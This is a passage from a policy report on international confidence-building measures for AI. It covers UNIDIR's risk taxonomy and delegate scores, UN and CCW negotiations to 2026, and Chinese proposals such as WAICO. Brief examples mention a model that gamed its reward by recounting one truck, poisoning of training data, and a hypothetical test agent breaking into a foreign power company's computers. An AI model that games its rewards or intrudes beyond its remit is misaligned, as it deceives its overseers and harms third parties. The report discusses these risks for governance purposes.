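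Labels for AI-generated content have the widest support. Both Brookings lists and both 2025 papers include them, because the two governments already want such labels at home and labeling reveals little about frontier models. Yet the presidents first adopted the nuclear principle, which required no technical exchange or new office and did not affect any company. The other proposals require specialists to meet repeatedly, and the official channel had not arranged such meetings even before it lapsed.

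In 2025, the Center for a New American Security proposed carrying the Political Declaration forward. This would have preserved an existing forum, but China had never joined it.

None of the first choices in the table is a hotline for one government to warn the other about an AI system that had gone wrong. Hass and Kahl's question about deepfakes came closest. But by May 2026, a senior American official was telling reporters, including the Los Angeles Times, that the White House wanted to discuss a channel of communication with Beijing. Anthropic's new model Mythos, which could break into computer systems, had alarmed both governments.

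## 2024: the UNIDIR list and what states said about it

About two weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, UNIDIR presented ten confidence-building measures for AI to delegates from a much wider group of countries. The earlier lists, from the Berkeley workshop and specialists on US–China relations, set out what experts wanted governments to do. Puscas, whose report came out in July 2024, asked the delegates to give each measure two scores, one for how acceptable it was and one for how much good it would do.

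### A map of risks, then a list

UNIDIR planned the project in two phases. In the first, Puscas interviewed seven specialists and sorted the risks that AI poses to international peace and security into six kinds. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) explains that diplomats had talked for years about individual risks, such as biased or unpredictable algorithms, without a shared understanding of how the risks connect. Her outside reviewers included Lauren Kahn and Sarah Shoker, who had both written about CBMs for AI. The examples in the table come from that study and its short version, *AI Risks Taxonomy* (Puscas, 2023).

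| Source of the danger | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The technology and its users | Safety: the system fails without being attacked | A model rewarded for spotting military trucks circles one truck and counts it again and again |
| | Cybersecurity: someone attacks the system | An intruder alters the training data so that the model learns the wrong lesson |
| | Human–machine interaction: people misuse a working system | Operators of the US Patriot missile system trusted it too much, which contributed to friendly-fire incidents in the early 2000s |
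| Effects on global security | Miscalculation | A language model's flawed intelligence summary influences a decision to use force |
| | Escalation | Early-warning software misreads an adversary's movements, and a government raises its alert level |
| | Proliferation | A model built to find new drugs helps someone design a toxic molecule |

These risks can make each other worse. An operator who trusts a system too much may not notice it failing, and a system that does hours of work in seconds leaves officials less time to calm a crisis.

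Puscas proposed no measures in this first phase. By the time she proposed any, the project had widened from military AI to any AI relevant to international security.

She first compared the CBMs that states already use for cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, and divided them into actions to take and constraints on what states do. Actions to take make a state more open, such as announcing a rocket launch, or help states work together, such as naming an official whom others can contact after a cyberattack. Constraints tell states what to avoid, such as holding military exercises above a certain size. States have adopted constraints less often in multilateral talks than in bilateral or regional ones.

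A reporting scheme for AI could run into the same problems as the one under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's members are supposed to tell each other about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but they submit few forms, and do so inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, although UNIDIR's specialists think unwillingness is the bigger problem. Even an honest form may make other states trust a country less if its agencies fail to coordinate or the form contradicts what is publicly known about its biotechnology industry. The questions on the form can also become outdated as science advances, which would probably happen sooner with AI.

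### The ten measures

Puscas calls her list "food for thought" and says it does not necessarily represent UNIDIR's position. Six of the ten measures come with two ways to carry them out, so the delegates had 16 options to score.

Under the least demanding measure, governments without a national AI strategy would publicly promise to write one, and others would share what they had learned from writing theirs. A strategy can signal that a government intends to use AI responsibly, but Puscas points out that it does not open a channel of communication with an adversary or explain what the government would do after an incident.

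Three measures concern how states check AI systems. Experts from different countries would work out common definitions and standards for AI safety, either in working-level meetings or in a new international forum. States could publish their general method for legal reviews of new weapons and name the departments involved, or pay to train reviewers in other countries. They could also publish what they have learned from testing and evaluating AI.

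Another two measures would bring specialists together. Officers from different armed forces could meet at agreed intervals to work through scenarios that might escalate, such as an encounter between autonomous systems. They would explain their doctrines and rules of engagement, then report back to their own institutions. A second version of these meetings would cover military uses of AI other than weapons. On the civilian side, governments could fund university research on AI safety and cybersecurity, or encourage track-two meetings at which scientists compare methods of red teaming and incident reporting.

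Two measures would set limits. States could identify uses of AI that are too dangerous and issue joint declarations about them, including promises not to use AI for certain purposes. They could also write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, with rules for avoiding escalation and red lines for deployment.

The ninth measure is meant to keep dangerous knowledge and weapons from spreading. A government could add AI to its domestic controls, or experts could raise the subject in bodies that deal with other weapons, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. The last measure would create a UN group of governmental experts (GGE), in which officials would meet regularly to draft CBMs for AI.

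The list does not include a crisis hotline or a separate entry for an incident database, although Puscas suggests in the text that states could start with such a database and add other forms of cooperation later.

### What delegates said in May 2024

UNIDIR discussed the list at a closed workshop at the end of May with delegates from every UN regional group. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they hear but not to reveal who said it, so Puscas reports the arguments without naming the countries that made them.

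The delegates discussed several times whether to begin at the regional or the multilateral level. One reason to start regionally was that regional organisations had already made progress on CBMs for cyberspace. Some argued, however, that small groups would develop local standards that would later be "impossible" to turn into common ones, and that malicious actors would move to countries without rules. Another argument for the UN was that adversaries have commonly agreed CBMs either there or bilaterally, and a regional forum may not include both of them. Most of the discussion treated the two levels as complementary.

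The term "AI" has no agreed definition and, unlike "submarine", does not refer to a single capability. Delegates worried that this would delay drafting measures. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without ever agreeing on what a space weapon is. The reply is fair for measures such as launch notices, because observers can recognise a launch without a definition. It helps less with incident reports, because a government has to know which events it has promised to report.

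Several delegates objected to treating AI mainly as a danger. AI can also improve battlefield awareness, possibly to the benefit of civilians, and help poorer countries meet development goals. They wanted security talks to focus on specific problems, such as malicious use or AI's effect on certain weapons. One participant thought that traditional CBMs would not be enough and that industry would have to be involved, because so much of the technology is dual-use (with both civilian and military uses).

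States that do not build advanced AI also wanted help acquiring expertise, which diplomats call capacity-building. They argued that a ministry without specialists can neither judge a proposed measure nor carry it out. They also wanted enough expertise to influence the measures, because some voluntary ones may later become binding law, and these states would then have to obey rules they had been unable to help write.

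Delegates found it useful that the list separated measures to take from measures to avoid. They also suggested ways to cooperate that were not separate entries on the list, including incident reports and a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly.

### The scores

Delegates at the workshop scored each option for acceptability and impact on a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 meant none, 2 low, 3 moderate and 4 high. Acceptability covered political acceptance and feasibility. Impact meant how much good delegates expected the measure to do. The table gives the average scores, starting with the most acceptable option.

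| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Hold track-two exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish lessons from testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
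| Hold military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Fund or train legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen domestic controls on proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
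| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates rated nearly everything highly. The scale ran from 1 to 4, and 28 of the 32 averages were 3 or higher. Even the proposed UN group scored 2.5 for acceptability, the midpoint of the scale.

The five most acceptable options all scored lower for impact than for acceptability, and the six least acceptable all scored higher for impact than for acceptability. Sorting a table by one of two rough scores tends to produce some of this pattern, but it also fits Puscas's explanation for the two ends of the list. A government can write a strategy alone and with little political difficulty, but a strategy does less to reassure others. Acceptability exceeded impact by the most for domestic civilian safety research, which delegates found acceptable but expected to achieve comparatively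 little.

Agreed principles for high-risk uses, by contrast, scored highest for impact but came eleventh for acceptability, probably because, as Puscas suggests, they imply a political commitment. Talks between armed forces address similar dangers without requiring a signed declaration, and they scored well for both impact and acceptability. The only other option to score at least 3.4 on both was raising AI in existing disarmament bodies.

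Puscas warns against reading the low scores for new institutions as a lack of interest in AI safety. Small delegations may have doubted that they could staff another forum, and others may have feared duplicating existing work. One participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Some respondents gave a new forum high scores. Because acceptability included feasibility, the average doesn't distinguish delegates who opposed the idea from those who merely thought it impractical.

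The score for a code of conduct may have more to do with negotiating tactics. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, some states want a treaty and insist that CBMs must not replace it. Such a state might think a code useful but still score it low to avoid weakening its position. On legal reviews, delegates preferred training reviewers over publishing information about their own reviews, which suggests that they were more willing to help than to disclose information.

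### One average, several possible rooms

Puscas does not say how many delegates voted. She shows the spread of votes as shading beside each average but gives no counts, an important omission for measures that need the consent of particular states.

The agreed principles for high-risk uses had an average acceptability of 3.2, which very different sets of votes could produce. If ten delegates voted, eight might have chosen 3 and two might have chosen 4, in which case everyone found the idea at least moderately acceptable. The average would be the same if seven chose 4, one chose 2 and two chose 1, but then two governments might refuse outright. If both were nuclear powers and the subject was nuclear weapons, the measure would fail where it was most needed.

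Later that year China stayed out of the Seoul text on nuclear weapons but accepted the narrower Lima sentence, so the wording matters a great deal. Both texts are agreements on a high-risk use of the kind Puscas listed, but the delegates she surveyed scored the general idea, with no particular use or partner in mind. The high score for military talks has the same limitation, because a delegate could welcome talks with an ally and reject them with a rival, but the survey allowed only one answer for both.

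Small differences between options also mean little. In a group of 20, an option's average would rise by 0.1 if two delegates each rated it one point higher. Puscas notes that delegates preferred international efforts against proliferation to domestic ones, and asks whether they valued shared knowledge or thought their own controls were already good enough. The gap was 0.2 for acceptability and 0.1 for impact, which is too small to support either explanation without the counts.

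Puscas calls the results illustrative and says that a larger group might have answered differently. UNIDIR also chose whom to invite, and states willing to attend a workshop on CBMs probably favour them more than other states do. Puscas does not name the countries, so readers cannot tell whether the United States, China or Russia took part. The scores do not commit any government, and a delegate may have given a personal judgement. Puscas concludes that states want to pursue CBMs and disagree mainly about how far to commit themselves. The survey supports this for the participants, but it is better evidence of which ideas diplomats could discuss without much controversy than of which measures rival states would adopt.

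### Later consultations

UNIDIR has since gathered views from many more states, though on somewhat different questions. It had already taken part in five regional consultations on military AI in the first half of 2024, before the Seoul summit. UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* summarises them. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened five more in 2025, and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes the results. Each included a table-top exercise, a format Puscas had recommended for clarifying states' positions.

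The 2025 exercise also produced scores, but for the assurances participants would want when buying three kinds of military AI: electronic warfare tools, swarms of uncrewed surveillance craft, and decision-support systems. Companies and civil society groups took part alongside states. The results therefore cannot be used to update the 2024 figures on CBMs. Afina reports that participants wanted neutral, independent channels for dealing with other states and with industry, without which mistrust could grow.

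She also found that many states would rather deliberate on military AI at the UN than in outside initiatives. This seems at odds with the last row of the 2024 survey, where a UN expert group ranked lowest on both scores. But the two groups of respondents were different, and a state can prefer the UN in general while doubting the value of another expert group. The General Assembly chose a lighter format than an expert group. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it agreed in 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, and GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) records that the first took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026.

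## 2024–2026: UN and regional security forums as venues

UNIDIR's survey did not commit any government to the measures it listed. To agree on one, states needed a forum with a mandate to discuss it. The UN already had an expert group on autonomous weapons, and from 2024 the General Assembly added separate discussions of military and civilian AI. CBMs came up in the discussions of weapons and military AI, usually as one topic among many.

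### Before a treaty, or after it?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, has a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Puscas, the chair put CBMs on the proposed timetable for the group's first session of 2023, and they were on the timetable again in March 2024.

Governments on both sides of the treaty debate supported CBMs but wanted different things from them. Pakistan, which wants a treaty, told the group in March 2023 that such measures make sense alongside binding rules but cannot replace them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had made a similar point in 2022. The worry is that governments that dislike a treaty could adopt a few voluntary measures and declare the problem solved.

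Türkiye wanted a step-by-step approach that gave priority to CBMs to prepare for later progress. Russia's 2022 working paper linked CBMs to regional and global security without tying them to a treaty. British diplomats argued that a binding instrument could not do enough to reduce risks and build confidence, but added that CBMs did not rule one out and that states would still need CBMs to implement it. In principle, then, Britain and Pakistan could both accept a treaty with CBMs attached, and they differ mainly over which should come first.

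Experience with older measures gives some support to both sides. The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the UN Secretary-General, is working on CBMs in 2026 and 2027. In its interim findings, published in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the board observes that states tend to drop out of measures that stand alone, which favours Pakistan's view. But measures also weaken when states abandon the agreement behind them, and the board thinks progress in times of low trust may depend on small practical steps that work without wider political agreement. Türkiye could cite both points. The board has heard a briefing from Puscas on CBMs for AI, and its full recommendations are due in June 2027.

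Delegations made less progress on what the measures would contain. In 2024, Puscas found no advanced discussion in any multilateral forum of what confidence-building measures for AI might look like or who would take part.

### What the expert group agreed in 2026

The group's mandate ran from 2024 to 2026. It had to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", and on "other possible measures" (CCW 2025). The second phrase left room for CBMs. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

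According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the report's contents at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them. It requires human judgement and control, lists ways to reduce risks during a weapon's life, and covers responsibility and accountability. In March 2023 the group had discussed "risk mitigation and confidence-building measures" as one topic, but his summary mentions only risk mitigation. States would carry out that mitigation domestically, as with most of the Political Declaration's measures.

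Delegations reached consensus, but Austria complained that a few of them had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said that the United States and Russia were among the states that had tried to weaken the text, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026). Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the final session. Russia welcomed the report but still saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and it wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

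The CCW's Review Conference was to make the next decision in Geneva in November. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Only 66 of them were among the convention's 128 parties, all of which had to agree. Diplomats told the Greek site InfoCom that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of the regulation that about 100 countries supported.

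The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that an expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding text was "still open".

The old dispute over CBMs therefore continues under the new mandate, although the drafters have a reason to write CBMs whether the instrument becomes a political declaration or a protocol. If it is a declaration, any CBMs in it will have no binding rules behind them, as Pakistan warned. If it is a protocol, the British argument applies, and states will need ways to show each other that they are carrying it out.

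### Military AI in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a few opponents cannot block a discussion there, though they can refuse to attend. It adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, on 24 December 2024. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that the resolution affirms that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

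The United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) contains replies from 31 states and the European Union. Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons (China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Britain and France) replied by the April 2025 deadline, but the United States and North Korea did not. Governments said that AI could leave less time for decisions, and that misunderstanding, miscalculation or technical failure could cause unintended escalation. Some noted that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that contain AI.

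The Secretary-General recommended a permanent dialogue on military AI, open to all states, according to a UN statement published by HCSS, a Dutch research centre. The General Assembly instead adopted Resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and asked UNODA to write a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

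| Resolution, December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 | The same five, with Argentina, Britain, the Central African Republic and France |

The vote counts come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution. The next year's resolution arranged only a meeting and a summary, but the US delegation said it risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

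Mexico proposed the nuclear resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Under it, states would keep human control and oversight of their nuclear command, control and communications systems until they had eliminated their nuclear weapons. Four of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, voted against it. The United States, Britain and France had all accepted the Seoul Blueprint's sentence on human control. Mexico's text covers whole systems, which makes it much broader than the Lima statement by Biden and Xi. That breadth may explain part of the opposition, as may the reference to elimination. Because of the votes against Mexico's text, the two presidents' narrower promise was worth more for confidence between rivals.

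### Three days in Geneva

The United States did not attend the June 2026 exchanges, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The rules admitted states, academics, campaigners and industry, according to UNODA, so China's government and the companies could take part.

UNODA's agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes CBMs at three points. Delegates could raise them when discussing how armed forces deploy and use AI, when discussing cooperation and training, and in an hour set aside for proposals of every kind, from ethical principles to law. The organisers also asked how differences in terminology "hinder dialogue and confidence building". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University was one of the two speakers invited to open that discussion.

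Klare reports that the proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Exchanges of information are the most recognisable as a CBM. The participants did not agree on any of the proposals, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. They largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do next.

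Irma Arguello, who heads an Argentine foundation and spoke in the session on cooperation, developed a more practical proposal in *Executive Summary*. She recommends that states set up ways to communicate about incidents, check military AI before they buy it, insist on being able to audit it, and plan how to retire it safely. Her brief includes five questions for governments to ask before signing a contract. Most of this is advice to buyers, which would help the states that had told UNIDIR they lacked expertise. Only the communication about incidents would directly reassure another country.

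GCSP, a Geneva training and research centre, thinks the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum for military AI, but it sees the reluctance of the great powers as an obstacle. Such a forum would also be of little use as a channel to Washington if the United States stayed away again.

### The civilian bodies

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on the technology's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to compare policies. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

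UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate, criticised the selection as opaque, and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

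Guterres expects the panel to let countries take part as equals whatever their technical abilities. That could help ministries without specialists judge proposed measures. If two rival governments accepted the same independent account of what models can do, they might also be slower to assume the worst about each other. The panel can therefore support CBMs, but it is not one itself, because a scientific assessment of AI in general does not show what a particular rival is building or why.

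Russia, which opposed the military resolution, has promoted a civilian one. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses. The Russian site CNews adds that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft and that the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The draft concerns the distribution of AI, and neither report mentions any exchange of warnings or test results. China's proposed world AI organisation would be another civilian venue.

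### Regional organisations

Regional bodies have more experience with CBMs than the UN's new AI forums. In 2013 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia, adopted its first measures for cyberspace. Puscas highlights one that is easy to transfer to AI. To reduce misunderstandings between states, the OSCE asked them to share lists of the terms they used at home, with the longer-term goal of agreeing on a common glossary. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams similarly compared their governments' definitions of military AI. The Organization of American States has also developed measures for cyberspace, and one of its officials briefed the UN's Advisory Board in 2026.

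The defence ministers of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, issued a joint statement on AI in the defence sector in February 2025. Their meeting is among neighbours, so cooperation there counts as adoption among partners. The ASEAN Regional Forum is more interesting for CBMs because its members include China, the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan and both Koreas. Unlike the OSCE, which leaves out China, it includes nearly all the pairs of states that the CBM lists are about. A shared list of terms or a directory of officials to contact would be a modest request, and neither would oblige a government to reveal anything about its models.

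### Where general-purpose models fall

| Forum | Subject | When a commercial language model comes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | Weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention | When it is part of such a weapon |
| General Assembly exchanges | Military AI, mainly apart from autonomous weapons | When armed forces use it, or when it affects international security |
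| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | AI outside the military domain | As long as the question is about civilian use |

The first description comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft of December 2025. It excludes a model that only recommends a target to an officer, because the officer decides whether to fire. Discussion of such systems belongs in the General Assembly's exchanges.

Those exchanges touch on civilian AI. The Secretary-General's report mentions a concern that civilian tools such as generative AI could add uncertainty to a conflict, and the June agenda included questions about how civilian models might strengthen cybersecurity or reveal new vulnerabilities. It also included the question "What is the 'military domain'?" The answer determines which forum may discuss the models at the centre of the OpenAI and Berkeley list.

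The way the UN divides a military system's life into stages adds to the difficulty. Its resolutions cover the stages from pre-design through development, testing, purchase and use, and UNODA's agenda emphasised early decisions about data. An army that orders a targeting system can influence those decisions, but when it licenses a commercial model, the company has already chosen the training data for other purposes, and the model enters the military domain only at purchase. Microsoft's director of digital diplomacy spoke in the session on these early stages, so the exchanges at least gave a company a chance to explain them.

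An accident would be harder to assign to a UN forum. Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing breaks into the computers of a foreign power company. The agent is not an autonomous weapon in the expert group's sense, and no army is using it. The Scientific Panel could study how often such incidents happen, and the Global Dialogue could compare national rules for preventing them. But the foreign government would first want to know whether the intrusion was a military operation, and until it knew, it could not tell which of the UN's discussions covered the incident.

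## 2023–2026: Chinese official and scholarly proposals

China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, but since 2021 its government has also published its own proposals, first on military AI and then on AI in general. Its main diplomatic texts never use the term "confidence-building measure", though several of the steps they propose would count as one. The texts also contain demands about technology and development that most Western lists leave out.

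### Military AI

The earliest of these texts is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its concerns about miscalculation, lost trust and escalation are much the same as those Horowitz and Scharre raised earlier that year. The paper calls on governments to hold policy dialogues, avoid using risky technologies prematurely, keep weapons under human control, and try to ensure that a person can suspend them at any time.

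The dialogues are a straightforward confidence-building measure. Human suspension is harder to classify, because a neighbour watching a drone cannot see whether anyone can stop it. The promise would reassure the neighbour only if the two armed forces explained or demonstrated their procedures, which the paper does not provide for.

China also asks major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". Outsiders cannot verify such a promise because it concerns intentions. American officials could also easily read it as a request for concessions from the United States alone.

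In April 2025 China sent the UN a shorter text from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It repeats the appeals for dialogue and avoiding miscalculation, and adds a system of testing graded by risk. China offers to discuss with other countries what it means by a "people-centered approach" to military AI. The text does not repeat the 2021 wording about suspending weapons at any time or self-restraint in research. The omission may mean little, since the text refers readers to the earlier paper.

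### The Initiative, the Action Plan and the Framework

China turned to AI in general with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), released about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Initiative calls for countries to exchange information on governance, discuss their policies, share best practices and set up tests based on how risky a system is. China and the other participants accepted similar steps at Bletchley. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the Initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains.

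The nearest thing to a Chinese catalog of CBMs is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued that July. Four of its proposals would qualify, at least in part:

- **Risk information:** countries would share information about AI safety risks and threats.
- **Emergency response:** they would develop ways to respond to those risks and threats.
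- **Mutual recognition:** they would build platforms for accepting each other's safety assessments.
- **Capacity-building:** leading AI countries would help developing ones with infrastructure, training, datasets and joint laboratories.

It also encourages companies, think tanks and standards bodies from different countries to talk to each other.

The information-sharing proposal is only part of one sentence and does not specify who would inform whom, how soon, or whether a government would have to report its own accidents. The August 2023 workshop discussed these questions but left most of them unsettled. The emergency-response proposal is just as vague, and could mean anything from a telephone line between two capitals to a national plan for switching off a faulty service.

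Mutual recognition is the most distinctive idea of the four. If Indonesia accepted a Chinese laboratory's test of a chatbot, the developer would not have to repeat the test in Jakarta. This requires less disclosure than a joint exercise, because the developer can show a certificate and keep the transcripts private. In their 2024 pilot, the allied institutes read transcripts to find out why their scores differed. A rival with only a certificate could not do this, so mutual recognition also requires more trust. The Action Plan lists mutual recognition among the ways to support developing countries, so its drafters were probably not thinking of the United States.

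In September 2025 China's main AI standards body, TC260, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes detailed technical recommendations for every stage of a system's life. These recommendations are domestic guidance, though the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, mentions cross-border governance and cooperation under multilateral mechanisms in very general terms.

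Publishing the Framework may build more confidence than the passages about cooperation do, because foreign officials can read it in Chinese or English and see which dangers Chinese specialists are preparing for. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the Framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed loss of control in Geneva sixteen months earlier. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it received much less attention in China than in the United States, but their finding is based on texts from April 2024 and is probably out of date.

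The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which creates a translation problem in all these texts. An agreement to report *anquan* incidents could cover a model that escapes its developer's control, a leak of personal data or a chatbot that spreads banned political content, and American negotiators would want to know which of these it included.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

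China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the July 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system. In 2023 China had supported discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI, and its Action Plan still called the UN the main channel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the ceremony and, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

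The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Brunei and Georgia. By November there were 38 signatories.

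China's legislature approved ratification of the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the foreign ministry said in a statement carried by Xinhua that China was the first country to ratify and that the ministry was still working to get the organisation running. Russia has also accepted the agreement. The Russian site Klerk gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it may have confused the two.

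RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these obliges a member to warn another about anything, though shared standards might one day include a common form for reporting incidents. Some members have reason to fear each other. Russia and Georgia fought a war in 2008, and Vietnam disputes islands with China. Confidence-building between such pairs would count as adoption between rivals. The United States has not joined WAICO.

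### What the two sets of lists share

| Measure | Chinese official texts | Western and UNIDIR lists |
|---|---|---|
| Policy dialogue | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing information about risks | Yes, without saying who reports | Yes, including incident databases |
| Human control of weapons | Yes | Yes, in the military lists |
| Emergencies | "Emergency response", undefined | Hotlines and crisis communication |
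| Safety tests | Mutual recognition of assessments | Joint testing and red teaming |
| Capacity-building | Central | In UNIDIR's list, missing from the 2023 workshop's |
| System cards | No | Yes |
| Table-top exercises | No | Yes |
| Open-source sharing and fewer technology barriers | Yes | No |
| No pursuit of absolute military advantage | Yes | No |

Content labels, which China already requires at home, also have support on both sides. China Daily quotes a Chinese expert who sees the labels and the Framework as signs that China is moving towards international practice.

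The measures that Chinese and Western proposals share are mostly forms of dialogue. Almost all the measures that would let foreigners examine a particular system are Western, while the demands that would require the largest concessions from the United States are all Chinese. The closest Chinese equivalent of a system card is a line in the Action Plan about sharing technical documentation, but that sharing is meant to help people build on open-source models.

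The Action Plan does not include a hotline, although Xi had reportedly been serious about one at Woodside. The plan was for all countries, and China may regard a hotline as something to settle with Washington alone.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Some of the most concrete Chinese ideas have come from outside the negotiating ministries. In 2020, Colonel Zhou Bo suggested US–China military confidence-building measures that would extend to AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy worked with Brookings on a glossary and a nuclear principle. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, argued in 2026 that China and the United States should build AI safety together.

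Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also served on the Global Commission on military AI, led the report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, China Telecom and the state-linked institute that tests Chinese models. The report proposes a UN-centred framework for managing frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and surveys the Chinese debate about it.

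These positions differ over whom China should work with. Zhou and Xiao start with China and the United States, the two powers that could harm each other most. This approach suits crisis measures such as a hotline, which needs only two parties. A UN framework suits common definitions and assessments of risk, but the United States did not attend the UN's exchanges on military AI in 2026.

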